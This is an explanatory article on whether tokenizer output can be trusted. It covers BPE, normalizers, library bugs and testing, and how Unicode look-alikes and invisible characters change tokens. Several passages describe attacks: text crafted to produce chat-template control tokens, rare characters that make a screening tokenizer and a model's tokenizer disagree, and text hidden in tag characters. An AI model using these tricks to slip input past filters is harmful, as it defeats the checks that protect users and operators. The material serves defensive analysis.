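# Can Tokenizer Output Be Trusted? The Robustness of Tokenization in Language Models

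## What does a tokenizer do, and what would it mean to trust its output?

A tokenizer is a program that encodes text as a sequence of whole numbers and decodes such sequences back into text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute only with the numbers. Each number, called a token ID, stands for one entry in a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. A fragment can be a letter, a punctuation mark, part of a word, or a whole word, often with the space in front of it. In its description of tiktoken, its open-source tokenizer, OpenAI says a token averages about four bytes of text.

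The tokenizer is separate from the model. Developers normally fix it first and then train the model on its output, so the model associates what it learns about a fragment with that fragment's ID. Zhang and Cao (2026) conclude in *Delta Tokenizer*, a paper on faster tokenization, that a system serving a model must return exactly the IDs that the developers used in training and evaluation. The implementation, files and settings that produced those IDs make up the reference tokenizer.

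People also use tokens for purposes that have little to do with running a model. Providers charge by the token, and chat software uses reserved tokens to mark which text came from the operator and which from the user. A log of token IDs also looks like a precise record of what a model received. Whether tokens are reliable enough for these uses depends on what happens inside the tokenizer.

### From text to token IDs

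OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes the sample answer "2 + 2 = 4." and the IDs that encode it. The sentence is stored as ten bytes, one per character: 50 for the digit 2, 32 for a space, 43 for the plus sign, and so on. (UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for each basic Latin character and up to four for others.) Suppose a chat program sends this answer back to the model as part of the conversation history, ahead of the user's next question.

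Before the tokenizer runs, a chat template wraps each message in markers for its author, its beginning and its end. For gpt-oss, the template puts five things before the sentence: a marker that opens the message; the word "assistant"; a marker that introduces a channel; the word "final", which separates the answer from the model's reasoning; and a marker that opens the content. It puts an end marker after the sentence. In the serving software that Zhang and Cao describe, the result is one long string of text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains software for running them, says that a conversation with any chat model is still a single sequence of tokens. The guide compares two models that developers tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, but that use different markers. It warns that either model would perform drastically worse with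 the wrong ones.

The tokenizer then searches the string for special tokens, which are reserved entries such as these markers, and turns each one directly into its ID. Later stages never split them. In gpt-oss, the ID is 200006 for the marker that opens a message, 200005 for the channel marker, 200008 for the content marker and 200007 for the end marker.

The remaining ordinary text first passes through the normalizer, if the tokenizer has one, which rewrites characters. Hugging Face's *Components*, a list of parts developers can use to build a tokenizer, includes normalizers that convert text to one of four standard Unicode forms, make it lowercase, or strip accents, turning é into e. None of these would change "2 + 2 = 4."

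Next the pre-tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces, typically words, runs of digits, punctuation and spaces. The cuts bind the stage that follows, because byte-pair encoding (BPE), the commonest method of tokenization, runs inside each piece and never joins text across two of them. The sample sentence falls into eight pieces, and each ends up as one token (␣ stands for a space):

| Piece | 2 | ␣+ | ␣ | 2 | ␣= | ␣ | 4 | . |
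|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 17 | 659 | 220 | 17 | 314 | 220 | 19 | 13 |

Here, BPE only joins one space to the plus sign and another to the equals sign. Where the spaces go is a design decision. In OpenAI's encoding for GPT-3, a space can also join the digit after it, so OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "2 + 2 = 4", without the full stop, as five tokens in that encoding and seven in GPT-4o's.

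The chat template adds six IDs to the eight in the table, so the wrapped answer has fourteen: 200006, 173781, 200005, 17196, 200008, the eight in the table, and 200007. When the model first generates the answer, the last ID is instead 200002, which marks a finished reply. OpenAI instructs developers in its harmony guide to replace it with 200007 before storing the message. Some tokenizers also have a final stage, the post-processor, which adds markers at the start and end of a text. If a program runs that stage on text that has already been through a chat template, the markers can appear twice, and Hugging Face warns that the duplicates hurt the model's performance.

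### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Byte pair encoding (BPE) began as a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle other words. Training starts from single characters. The program counts every pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. The only setting is the number of repetitions. The result is an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies in the same order to encode new text.

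A toy version needs five letters and three merges. Let the vocabulary be l = 0, o = 1, w = 2, e = 3, r = 4, and let the merges, in order, be:

1. l + o → lo (ID 5)
2. lo + w → low (ID 6)
3. e + r → er (ID 7)

Encoding "lower" starts with l, o, w, e, r. The first merge gives lo, w, e, r. The second gives low, e, r. The third gives low, er, and the output is [6, 7]. The order of the merges also matters. If an extra merge w + e were at the top of the list, the same word would become lo, we, r, because w would already be merged with e and could not merge with lo.

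The example simplifies one from Sennrich and colleagues, who learned four merges from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" and used a symbol for the end of a word. Their merges split "lower" into low and er even though it was not among the four words, and this ability to handle unseen words is the method's appeal. Most current models apply BPE to bytes instead of characters. A byte has only 256 possible values, against more than 130,000 Unicode characters, so 256 starting symbols cover any text. However, a token may then hold only part of a character. In a Japanese birthday greeting from OpenAI's token-counting guide, the GPT-4o encoding splits the character 誕 into two tokens, one with two of its three bytes and one with the third.

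Decoding is much simpler than encoding. The tokenizer looks up the fragment for each ID and joins them, without checking whether the merges would have produced that sequence. So [5, 2, 7], which is lo + w + er, also decodes to "lower". The toy vocabulary gives three ways to build "low" and two ways to build "er", so six sequences decode to "lower", and the number grows steeply with the length of the text.

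Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, call the sequence that the tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization. Any other sequence from the same vocabulary that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) writes T(x) for the set of all tokenizations of a text x, and t_c for the canonical one. T(x) can be drawn as a graph in which each position in the text is a point, each vocabulary entry that matches the text between two positions is an arrow, and every route from the first point to the last is a tokenization. The encoder always takes the canonical route, but a model that writes its answer token by token could, in principle, take another and emit lo, w, er for *lower*.

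The definition does not quite fit when a normalizer changes the text. If the tokenizer strips accents, the sequence it produces for "é" decodes to "e", so strictly speaking it is a tokenization of a different text.

Two other common methods are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece, which Google used in its BERT models, keeps a word whole if it is in the vocabulary and otherwise splits it by taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits. Unigram assigns probabilities to the possible ways of splitting a text and picks the most probable one.

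### Five things that "trust" could mean

Someone who asks whether a tokenizer's output is trustworthy may have any of these claims in mind, and each has its own test.

1. The same text always gives the same tokens. *Test:* encode one text repeatedly, on different machines and software versions, and compare the lists of IDs.
2. Every model receives the same tokens for the same text. *Test:* encode one text with the tokenizers of two models and compare the lists.
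3. Different texts give different tokens, and decoding recovers the text. *Test:* encode a text, decode the result and compare it with the original byte by byte.
4. Ordinary text cannot produce reserved tokens. *Test:* type the string of a special token into a user message and look for its reserved ID in the output.
5. An outsider can check a reported token sequence. *Test:* encode the text independently with the reference tokenizer and compare the result with the report.

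A tokenizer can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that turned every text into the single ID 0 would pass the first test perfectly and would be useless for the third. Showing that a tokenizer is deterministic, the property most often advertised in documentation, therefore proves less than it may seem to. Even determinism needs to be stated carefully. Zhang and Cao require that, for a text x and a frozen configuration c, their tokenizer's IDs equal those of the reference: IDs(x, c) = IDs_ref(x, c). Because c is frozen, the equation doesn't cover what happens after somebody updates the software or changes a setting.

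One test covers both parts of the third claim. If decoding returns the original for every text, then no two texts can share a token sequence, because the decoder could return only one of them. OpenAI describes BPE as "reversible and lossless" and illustrates this by encoding and decoding "hello world" with tiktoken. Hugging Face's decoder omits special tokens by default, so anyone repeating the exercise with that library has to change this setting first. Even if a tokenizer passes the test, decoding a token sequence and encoding the resulting text may produce different tokens. In the toy vocabulary, [5, 2, 7] decodes to "lower", which encodes to [6, 7].

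*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) gives a formula for the fourth claim. Let E be the encoder and C the set of reserved IDs that the chat template uses. The claim holds when E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker might choose, meaning that no such text produces a reserved ID when encoded. A round-trip test could miss a violation, because a special token's string could encode to its reserved ID and then decode to the same string, leaving the text unchanged.

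OpenAI's token-counting guide gives a small example of the fifth test. It counts the tokens in a six-message prompt locally and compares the result with the count from OpenAI's servers. The two agree, at 129 tokens for GPT-4 and 124 for GPT-4o. The local function has to add fixed allowances for the template, three tokens per message plus a few more, and OpenAI calls the result an estimate because the way of counting may change from model to model. Matching counts also don't guarantee matching IDs. "tiktoken is great!" is six tokens in both the GPT-4 and GPT-4o encodings, but the first word splits as t, ik, token in the first and t, ikt, oken in the second. When the model itself wrote the text, an accurate record may contain a non-canonical sequence, so a mismatch with the reference tokenizer doesn't prove that the report is false.

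### Who could interfere

Any of the five claims could fail through error. Three kinds of manipulator, who differ in what they control, could also try to make the claims fail.

An attacker may control the text, either as the user or as the author of a web page or document that a tool later places in the prompt. Yang and colleagues assume that this attacker chooses words but never token IDs, and knows the template and every reserved string because the developers of open-weight models publish both. The attacker mainly threatens the fourth claim, by writing text that might encode to another speaker's markers. They also threaten the third claim if they can find two different texts that the tokenizer maps to the same IDs.

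An attacker who controls the tokenizer's files has wider reach. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the reference page for its library, explains that a program can load an entire tokenizer from one JSON file, either from a local disk or from the company's public hub. Unless the programmer specifies a version, the program downloads the current one from the main branch. Someone who edits the file could reorder the merges, as in the "lower" example, so that the same text would give different tokens after the edit, undermining the first claim. If only some copies of a model use the edited file, the second claim fails between those copies and the rest, even though the model is the same. The third and fourth claims are also vulnerable because the file sets the normalizer and the list of special tokens.

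Whoever runs the model, usually a company that returns text and a token count to a paying customer, controls the reported tokens. This manipulator threatens the fifth claim and has a motive to misreport when the price depends on the count. It can run the reference tokenizer correctly on unaltered text and still send the customer a different list of tokens or a larger count.

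## Does the same text always produce the same tokens?

Ordinary encoding involves no randomness, so the same text should always produce the same token IDs if the program, files and settings stay the same. But the IDs also depend on the vocabulary, the merge list, the pre-tokenizer's pattern, the normalizer, the tables that classify Unicode characters, the added tokens, various flags, and the software version. Developers have got most of these wrong at one time or another. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the wrong IDs usually still decode to the right text.

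For this reason, *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte et al., 2026) counts an implementation as exact only if it returns the same IDs in the same order as the reference tokenizer, given the same text and special-token settings.

### Vocabulary and merge list

The tokens depend on the encoding procedure as well as the vocabulary. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) illustrates this with the word "quantize". Standard BPE splits it into qu, an, tize. A program that ignores the merges and repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits, from left to right, gets quanti, z, e. One that looks for the fewest tokens gets quant, ize. All three procedures are deterministic and use the same vocabulary. Once the merge list and the procedure are fixed, BPE can produce only one encoding of a given text, though some researchers call it "non-deterministic"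 because the vocabulary allows several.

A setting called ignore_merges can change how a tokenizer encodes text. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), a paper on tokenizing with graphics processors, describes this setting, which Llama 3 and gpt-oss use. When it is on, the encoder first checks whether a whole piece is in the vocabulary and, if so, returns that entry's ID without merging anything. Suppose the toy vocabulary from the previous section also had an entry for "lower", with ID 8, that no merge produces. The word would encode as [8] with the setting on and as [6, 7] with it off.

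Sawada and Goyal also measured how changing the merges after training affects a model. They encoded prompts for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in several ways, changing nothing else. The ARC and MMLU scores are the shares of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The translation scores come from COMET, a program that rates translation quality. The last column uses MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

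| How the prompt was encoded | ARC | MMLU | German to English | Czech to English | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merges | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.502 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| Merges in random order | 0.853 | 0.617 | 0.478 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| 149,802 merges deleted | 0.860 | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.531 | 0.170 |
| Single characters | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.520 | 0.399 |
| Longest match, left to right | 0.903 | 0.705 | 0.495 | 0.633 | 0.985 |
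| Fewest tokens | 0.863 | 0.678 | 0.494 | 0.633 | 0.927 |

Corrupting the merge list barely affected scores on multiple-choice tasks, where the model writes very little, but it ruined open-ended writing. Some outputs had spaces between the letters. The deletions in the table are extreme. Removing 149,802 merges from Qwen-2's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 151,645 tokens, leaves an encoder that works almost character by character. Deleting one merge also disables every merge that builds on it, so without l + o, the toy tokenizer can never produce "low". Smaller deletions did much less harm, although the paper is inconsistent about where the decline begins. The text describes performance as stable after 107,060 and even 115,604 deletions, while a caption puts the start of the decline at about 70,000.

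The two methods that don't use a merge list, longest match and fewest tokens, did surprisingly well. They changed the encoding of every prompt in the open-ended test, but only modestly. On a scale where 0 means identical sequences, their average edit distances from the standard encoding were 0.17 and 0.14, against 0.96 for shuffled merges. Both methods lowered translation scores, most clearly from Czech. The gain of more than three points on ARC is odd because it came from an encoding the model wasn't trained on, and an experiment with one model can't show whether it would recur.

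### The pre-tokenizer's pattern

Pre-tokenizers usually cut text with a regular expression, a pattern that describes which characters belong together. The pattern differs between model families. Llama 3.1's allows up to three digits in a piece and Qwen3's allows one, so "2026" becomes 202 and 6 for Llama and four single-digit pieces for Qwen. A program that supports many models therefore needs the right pattern for each, and several programs have used the wrong one.

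llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers, needed a general repair of this stage in 2024. llama.cpp's *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization (#6920)* brought in changes for DeepSeek's models, added functions that split text with Unicode-aware patterns, and added tokenizer tests for numbers.

The tokenizer for Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, had a narrower fault. Hugging Face's software offered a "slow" version written in Python and a "fast" version written in Rust. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, the Hugging Face user sanderland gave both versions the string ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION". The fast version returned four tokens, each a word with the full stop before it. The slow version returned eleven, with every full stop separate and three of the words split in two, because it was using an old pre-tokenizer pattern. The reply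 to the report included the correct pattern. According to the reply, Hugging Face's software would now load the fast version even if the programmer asked for the slow one.

In late 2025, a similar problem became known in a newer model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503. Mistral AI published a runnable example, the word *The* in single quotation marks. The company's own library, mistral-common, encodes it as [1, 1039, 1784, 1039], which is a start-of-text marker, a quotation mark, the word, and another quotation mark. Hugging Face's Transformers library returned [1, 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039], with *T* and *he* as separate tokens. The correct pattern is identical to the one in the reply about Mistral-Nemo. It keeps an opening punctuation mark in the same piece as the word that follows, so BPE can build *The*. The wrong output is what one would expect from a pattern with a special rule for English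 contractions, which would cut after *'T* as if it were the end of "don't".

Mistral AI found a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens, which could still mean dozens of wrong tokens in a 10,000-token prompt. The discrepancy also affected people who had fine-tuned the model with the faulty tokenizer. The company expected further training to reduce the effect over time, but warned of slower training and possibly worse results.

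The fix caused a smaller problem. Transformers began warning users, including some who weren't using a Mistral model, that they were loading a tokenizer with an incorrect pattern. One user complained in the same discussion about seeing the warning thousands of times while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer. The warning included a recommendation to change a setting, so a user who followed it could have replaced a correct pattern with a wrong one.

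When two libraries tokenize the same text differently, a user can tell that something is wrong but not which library to fix, unless someone has specified which one is right. In Mistral AI's documentation, *Tokenization* refers readers to mistral-common for the "ground truth".

Some developers have removed the pre-tokenizer for speed. Siavashi and colleagues discuss two programs that run BPE on graphics processors, BlockBPE and GPUTOK, both of which leave out the regular expression. As a result, GPUTOK joins pairs that the reference tokenizer keeps apart.

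### Normalizers and Unicode tables

A missing normalizer can also change the tokens. Qwen3's tokenizer converts text to a standard Unicode form called NFC before splitting it into tokens. OpenAI's tiktoken has no normalizer, so Zhang and Cao could not use it for Qwen3. It did return the right IDs for gpt-oss, which doesn't need a normalizer.

Even two programs with the same normalizer and the same pattern can split the same text differently. A pattern typically contains instructions such as "match any letter", and the program looks up which code points are letters in tables from the Unicode Consortium. New versions of Unicode add characters. A program with the new tables groups a recently added letter with the letters around it, while a program with older tables doesn't treat that code point as a letter and may split the text there. The tokenizer's file doesn't determine which tables are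 used, because they are part of the software that reads the file.

Zhang and Cao found this problem in Gigatoken, an open-source tokenizer built for speed. They encoded each of 3.8 billion web documents (12.3 trillion characters in total) with eleven tokenizers, including those of Qwen3, Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3. Gigatoken 0.9.0 differed from the Hugging Face reference in 558 of the 41.8 billion encodings, or about one in 75 million. In each of the 554 cases they had archived, the cause was a rare character that the two programs treated differently because Gigatoken used newer Unicode data. When they built a version of Gigatoken with the reference's Unicode data, all 41.8 billion encodings matched.

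A rate of one in 75 million is probably negligible for somebody processing ordinary web pages, but it is low only because the characters in question hardly ever occur there. Both programs are deterministic, so a text that makes them disagree once will make them disagree every time. The software and the Unicode tables are public, so an attacker can list the characters whose classification changed between versions and try each in both programs until one produces different IDs. In *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao count about 9,700 code points on which tables for Unicode 15.0 and 16.0 differ. Not all of them will change the IDs, since a cut in a different place makes no difference if BPE would not have merged across it anyway, but the attacker needs only one that does. If a company screens text with one program and feeds its model with the other, the attacker can then make sure that the model receives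 tokens that were never screened.

The perfect score of the corrected version has the same limitation. If we treat the documents as independent draws, zero failures in 3.8 billion suggest, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in 1.3 billion for any one tokenizer (three divided by the number of trials). This bound applies to text that resembles the sample, not to text written to cause a failure.

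### Added tokens, flags and software versions

Developers often add tokens to a finished vocabulary, mostly markers for chat templates and tools, and don't always record them in one place. Zhang and Cao report that the main tokenizer file of Qwen3.5-0.8B lists 26 such strings and a separate configuration file lists seven more. A program that reads only the main file will split those seven strings as if they were ordinary text. Added tokens can also be the only difference between the tokenizers of successive models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the same merges, pattern and normalizer as DeepSeek-V3 and keeps its 818 special strings, but adds 465 more. The two models will therefore produce the same tokens for almost any text that doesn't contain one of the new strings.

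Flags determine, among other things, whether the tokenizer puts markers at the start and end of a text, and the effect of a flag can depend on the software version. For example, Transformers was wrongly adding an end-of-sequence (eos) token, which marks the end of a text, to the output of Mistral tokenizers. vLLM, a program that serves models to many users at once, added what its developers call a "Hack to fix wrongly added eos token". Until a corrected version of Transformers came out, vLLM checked whether the last ID was the end marker and, if so, removed it. So the same text with the same tokenizer file could end in a different ID depending on the version of Transformers and on whether the user called it directly or through vLLM.

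### Earlier requests

A tokenizer should encode a text the same way regardless of what it encoded before. But tokenizers built for speed often cache results from earlier calls, which can make the output depend on those calls.

Zhang and Cao found that fastokens 0.1.2, an optional tokenizer for the serving program SGLang, could produce different tokens for the same text. They replayed 279 requests from growing conversations through one running copy, in their original order, and 78 got wrong token IDs. The tokenizer had reused tokens from the previous request without checking whether the newly added text changed them. In the failure they traced in detail, it produced 9,098 tokens instead of 9,097. When they encoded the same text alone in a freshly started copy, the result was correct in all 20 attempts.

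While working on *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao had already found a similar fault in a tokenizer they describe as widely deployed but do not name. It could return different IDs for a text if it had previously encoded the beginning of that text, provided that beginning was at least 4,096 characters long. Long chats meet this condition because each request repeats the conversation so far and adds a little. In a large replay, 39 of 40 sampled sessions differed from the reference, although every test that started the program afresh had passed. The wrong list had the right number of tokens, so counting them would not have revealed the error. Zhang and Cao reported the bug to the developers with steps to reproduce it.

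A determinism test that only encodes a text twice in a row could miss both faults. The test has to include a long-running copy of the program with a realistic history.

### Randomness on purpose, and randomness in the model

Sometimes developers want the same text to produce different tokens. A model that always sees a word split the same way during training may learn little about the word's parts. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed in 2020, varies the split by ignoring merges at random. At every step, the encoder lists the possible merges, drops each one with probability p, and applies the highest-ranked merge left. It stops when none are left.

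Take "lower" in the toy vocabulary with p = 0.1. At the start, two merges are possible, l + o and e + r. The encoder makes the first with probability 0.9. It makes the second with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, when only the first is struck out. With probability 0.01 it loses both and stops, leaving five single letters. Following every branch to its end gives these chances:

| Tokens | Probability |
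|---|---|
| low, er | 0.8748 |
| low, e, r | 0.0810 |
| lo, w, er | 0.0162 |
| l, o, w, e, r | 0.0100 |
| lo, w, e, r | 0.0090 |
| l, o, w, er | 0.0090 |

All six possible tokenizations of the word appear, but the canonical one comes up about seven times in eight. Unigram tokenizers can produce similar variation more directly by sampling a split according to its probability instead of taking the most probable one.

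Both methods are meant for training, and developers normally switch them off when a finished model is in use. For their correctness proof in *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao explicitly assume that BPE-dropout is off. If someone leaves it on by mistake, the tokenizer still works as designed, but with the wrong setting. This is easy to recognise because encoding a short text a few hundred times in the same process will produce several different token lists.

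People also blame the tokenizer for variation that arises after tokenization. A chatbot that answers the same question in two ways has usually received the same tokens both times. Most chatbots pick each next token partly at random. Even without this randomness, the model's arithmetic can vary slightly, because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change as a result.

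If two runs give different answers but their input IDs match, the tokenizer isn't the cause. Zhang and Cao also compared answers to check their own tokenizer. They had a model always choose the most probable next token and compared 550 of its answers using their tokenizer with those using the reference tokenizer. All 550 matched. Identical answers alone would be weak evidence of identical tokens, though, since a model can easily give the same answer to a slightly different token sequence.

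### Testing, pinning and re-checking

The usual way to find tokenizer errors is differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs. This can be done in a few lines of code. In *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, a Hugging Face discussion about Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a participant encodes a short chat with the Hugging Face tokenizer and mistral-common, then prints whether the token lists and the formatted texts match. If the texts differ, the chat template is wrong, and if only the tokens differ, the error occurs in a later step. The proposed fix passed the tests except those with system prompts.

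The results of such a test depend on its inputs. In *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao describe an error in some versions of their program, which used character tables from Unicode 15.0 while the reference used 16.0. About 60 million artificial test strings failed to reveal the error because the generator also used the older tables and could never produce the characters that triggered it. Two hours of testing on real web text exposed it. Small artificial test sets also missed another bug, which a larger mixed set of a million inputs revealed within a minute. Zhang and Cao then reduced that bug to a six-character example.

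They also compare the pre-tokenizer's cuts separately from the final IDs. A program can cut a piece in the wrong place and still return the right IDs if no merge would have crossed the cut. The error stays hidden until a text contains a merge that would cross it. Because a test that finds no errors may be a bad test, they also introduce faults deliberately. In the later paper, they removed one safeguard, a check on Unicode normalization, and ran 100,000 difficult strings through Qwen3's tokenizer. This time 2,115 came out wrong, which confirms that the strings can reveal the kind of error the check prevents.

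Tests only cover the versions they were run on, so engineers also pin versions, which means fixing which files and software a system may load. Zhang and Cao do this with SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint from a file's contents. Their system recognises the fingerprints of eleven tokenizer files and uses the reference tokenizer for any other file. They found 146 other public model repositories with a file identical to one of the eleven. In another 48, the file was different but the tokenizer was the same, usually because the JSON was formatted differently. A changed fingerprint is therefore a reason to check the tokenizer, but it doesn't prove that the tokens have changed.

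Nor does an unchanged fingerprint prove that they haven't. Added tokens may come from another file, as with Qwen3.5, and the Unicode tables come with the software. Zhang and Cao therefore also compare the configuration that the program has actually loaded, and for *TokTier* they fixed the version of the Hugging Face library (0.22.2). (Pinning also says nothing about whether the original file was trustworthy, which is a matter for signatures.)

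Faults that depend on earlier requests can remain despite these measures, so *TokTier* also re-checks a sample of live traffic. A background process encodes each sampled text again with the reference tokenizer and sets aside any mismatch for investigation. To test it, Zhang and Cao planted 434 errors in 2,999 requests. At a sampling rate of 10%, the process picked 39 of the faulty requests and recognised all 39. It raised no false alarms on the 265 sound requests it picked.

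If a fraction s of requests is re-checked at random, the chance of catching at least one of n faulty requests is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At a 5% re-check rate, this gives 49% for 13 faulty requests and 88% for 42. Zhang and Cao measured similar rates, with half of the runs of errors detected within 13 faulty requests and 90% within 42. Random re-checking works well for recurring bugs. But an attacker who needs only one request with a carefully chosen character has a 95% chance of avoiding the check, and even if that request is checked, the model has probably read the tokens by then.

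## How do Unicode variants, look-alike letters and invisible characters change the tokens?

Unicode often provides several ways to write text that looks the same. A tokenizer receives code points and bytes, not the displayed text, so two passages that look identical may produce different tokens. A normalizer can remove some of this variation, but many tokenizers don't have one.

### Three examples in bytes

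The letter é has its own code point, U+00E9, but a writer can also build it from two code points, an ordinary e and a combining accent (U+0301) that software draws over the letter before it. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look identical in most fonts but have different code points, which makes them homoglyphs. A zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break and takes up no room on the screen.

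| What the reader sees | Code points | Bytes | Starting IDs in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| é | U+00E9 | C3 A9 | 127, 102 |
| é | U+0065, U+0301 | 65 CC 81 | 68, 136, 223 |
| a | U+0061 | 61 | 64 |
| а | U+0430 | D0 B0 | 140, 108 |
| nothing | U+200B | E2 80 8B | 158, 222, 233 |

The last column gives the IDs of the single bytes, which BPE starts from. For printable basic Latin characters, the ID is the byte's value minus 33. For example, the digit 2 is byte 50, so it had ID 17 in the sample sentence "2 + 2 = 4."

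BPE then applies its learned merges to these bytes. A pair as common as C3 A9 usually has its own merge, so the first é normally becomes one token. That merge doesn't apply to the second é, which doesn't contain those two bytes. The Cyrillic а shares no byte with the Latin a, so a word that contains it can't have the same tokens as the all-Latin word.

The toy tokenizer from the first section encodes "lower" as [6, 7], which is low + er. Suppose the zero-width space has ID 9 and is inserted after the l. The l and o are no longer adjacent, so the tokenizer can't merge them into lo, and without lo it can't build low. It can still merge e + r, so the output is [0, 9, 1, 2, 7]. If the zero-width space comes after the w instead, all three merges still work and the output is [6, 9, 7]. Replacing the o with a Cyrillic о (ID 10) gives [0, 10, 2, 7]. In a real tokenizer, the pre-tokenizer may also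 split the word at the invisible character, since it isn't a letter.

### Full-width letters and other invisible characters

Chinese, Japanese and Korean typography includes Latin letters as wide as the surrounding characters. The full-width Ａ is U+FF21, or the bytes EF BC A1 in UTF-8. Readers may notice the extra width but will still read it as an A.

Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often appear in the same line as English. One of them, U+202E, makes software display the characters after it in reverse. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a request to send money to account 1234. The stored text contained the control followed by 4321, which the screen showed as 1234. A translation program, which works from the stored order, produced a French sentence about account 4321.

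Tag characters correspond one for one to the printable ASCII characters (basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation), but most software doesn't display them. They have a legitimate use in the emoji flags of Scotland and Wales, which consist of a black flag followed by an invisible region code. Tag characters can also hide text in a message. A byte-level tokenizer encodes the hidden text like any other, so the model receives it.

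A variation selector specifies which form of the preceding character to display, such as the coloured heart emoji instead of the plain black symbol. Unicode has 256 of these selectors. After an ordinary letter, a selector usually changes nothing on the screen, but anyone who copies the text also copies the selector.

### What normalization repairs

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave alike, as the two versions of é do. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and connects characters that share a basic identity but may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as Ａ and A, or the superscript ⁵ and 5.

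The four normalization forms combine a choice of equivalence with a choice between splitting characters and joining them:

- NFD splits characters into their canonical parts.
- NFC does the same and then joins the parts again where it can.
- NFKD also replaces compatibility characters with their plainer equivalents.
- NFKC does what NFKD does and then joins the parts.

All four Unicode normalization forms also put combining marks in a fixed order. If one writer types q, then a dot above, then a dot below, and another types the dots in the opposite order, the normalized texts match.

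| Original | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e + accent | é | e + accent | é | e + accent |
| ligature ﬁ | ﬁ | ﬁ | fi | fi |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |
| full-width Ａ | Ａ | Ａ | A | A |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |
| zero-width space | zero-width space | zero-width space | zero-width space | zero-width space |

No Unicode normalization form merges look-alike Latin and Cyrillic letters, because Unicode encodes them as different characters. The forms also don't remove zero-width spaces, direction controls, tag characters or variation selectors. A developer who adds a normalizer to stop disguised text will therefore miss most of the disguises.

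Joining two texts that were normalized separately may also produce a text that isn't normalized. If the first ends in "a" and the second starts with a combining circumflex, each is in NFC, but the joined text isn't, because NFC replaces that pair with "â". Zhang and Cao therefore let their tokenizer divide a long text only at points where normalization can't act across the cut.

### The skeleton test for look-alikes

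Look-alikes need a different test, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines mainly for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses. It converts each string into a "skeleton" and calls two strings confusable if their skeletons are identical. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. Put the characters in the order in which a screen would show them.
2. Convert the result to NFD.
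3. Delete the characters that software normally doesn't display, including zero-width characters and variation selectors.
4. Replace every remaining character with the prototype that a published table gives for it.
5. Convert the result to NFD again.

If someone writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic а in place of each Latin a, step 4 replaces both with the Latin letter, and the skeleton matches that of the real name. The test also catches "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope" but is written entirely in Cyrillic, so a simpler check for words that mix alphabets would accept it.

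The table maps about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post on checking user names, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The table and NFKC disagree because the table goes by appearance. For example, it maps the old long s (ſ) to the f it resembles, while NFKC turns it into s.

Skeletons are useful for comparing strings but make poor input for a model. The prototype of the digit 1 is the letter l, so feeding skeletons to a model would corrupt every number containing a 1. The Unicode Consortium also warns that a search for possible look-alikes will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words, because so many letters in the two alphabets resemble each other. A match is most informative when the goal is to protect a particular name.

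### Which tokenizers normalize

| Tokenizer | Normalizer | é and e + accent | Ａ and A | Cyrillic а and Latin a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 | none | different tokens | different tokens | different tokens |
| Qwen3 | NFC | same tokens | different tokens | different tokens |
| BERT (uncased) | lowercases, strips accents, deletes control and format characters | same tokens, those of e | different tokens | different tokens |
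| T5 | NFKC with some additional rules | same tokens | same tokens | different tokens |

BERT and T5 are older Google models. All the newer tokenizers in the table either leave the text alone or apply only NFC.

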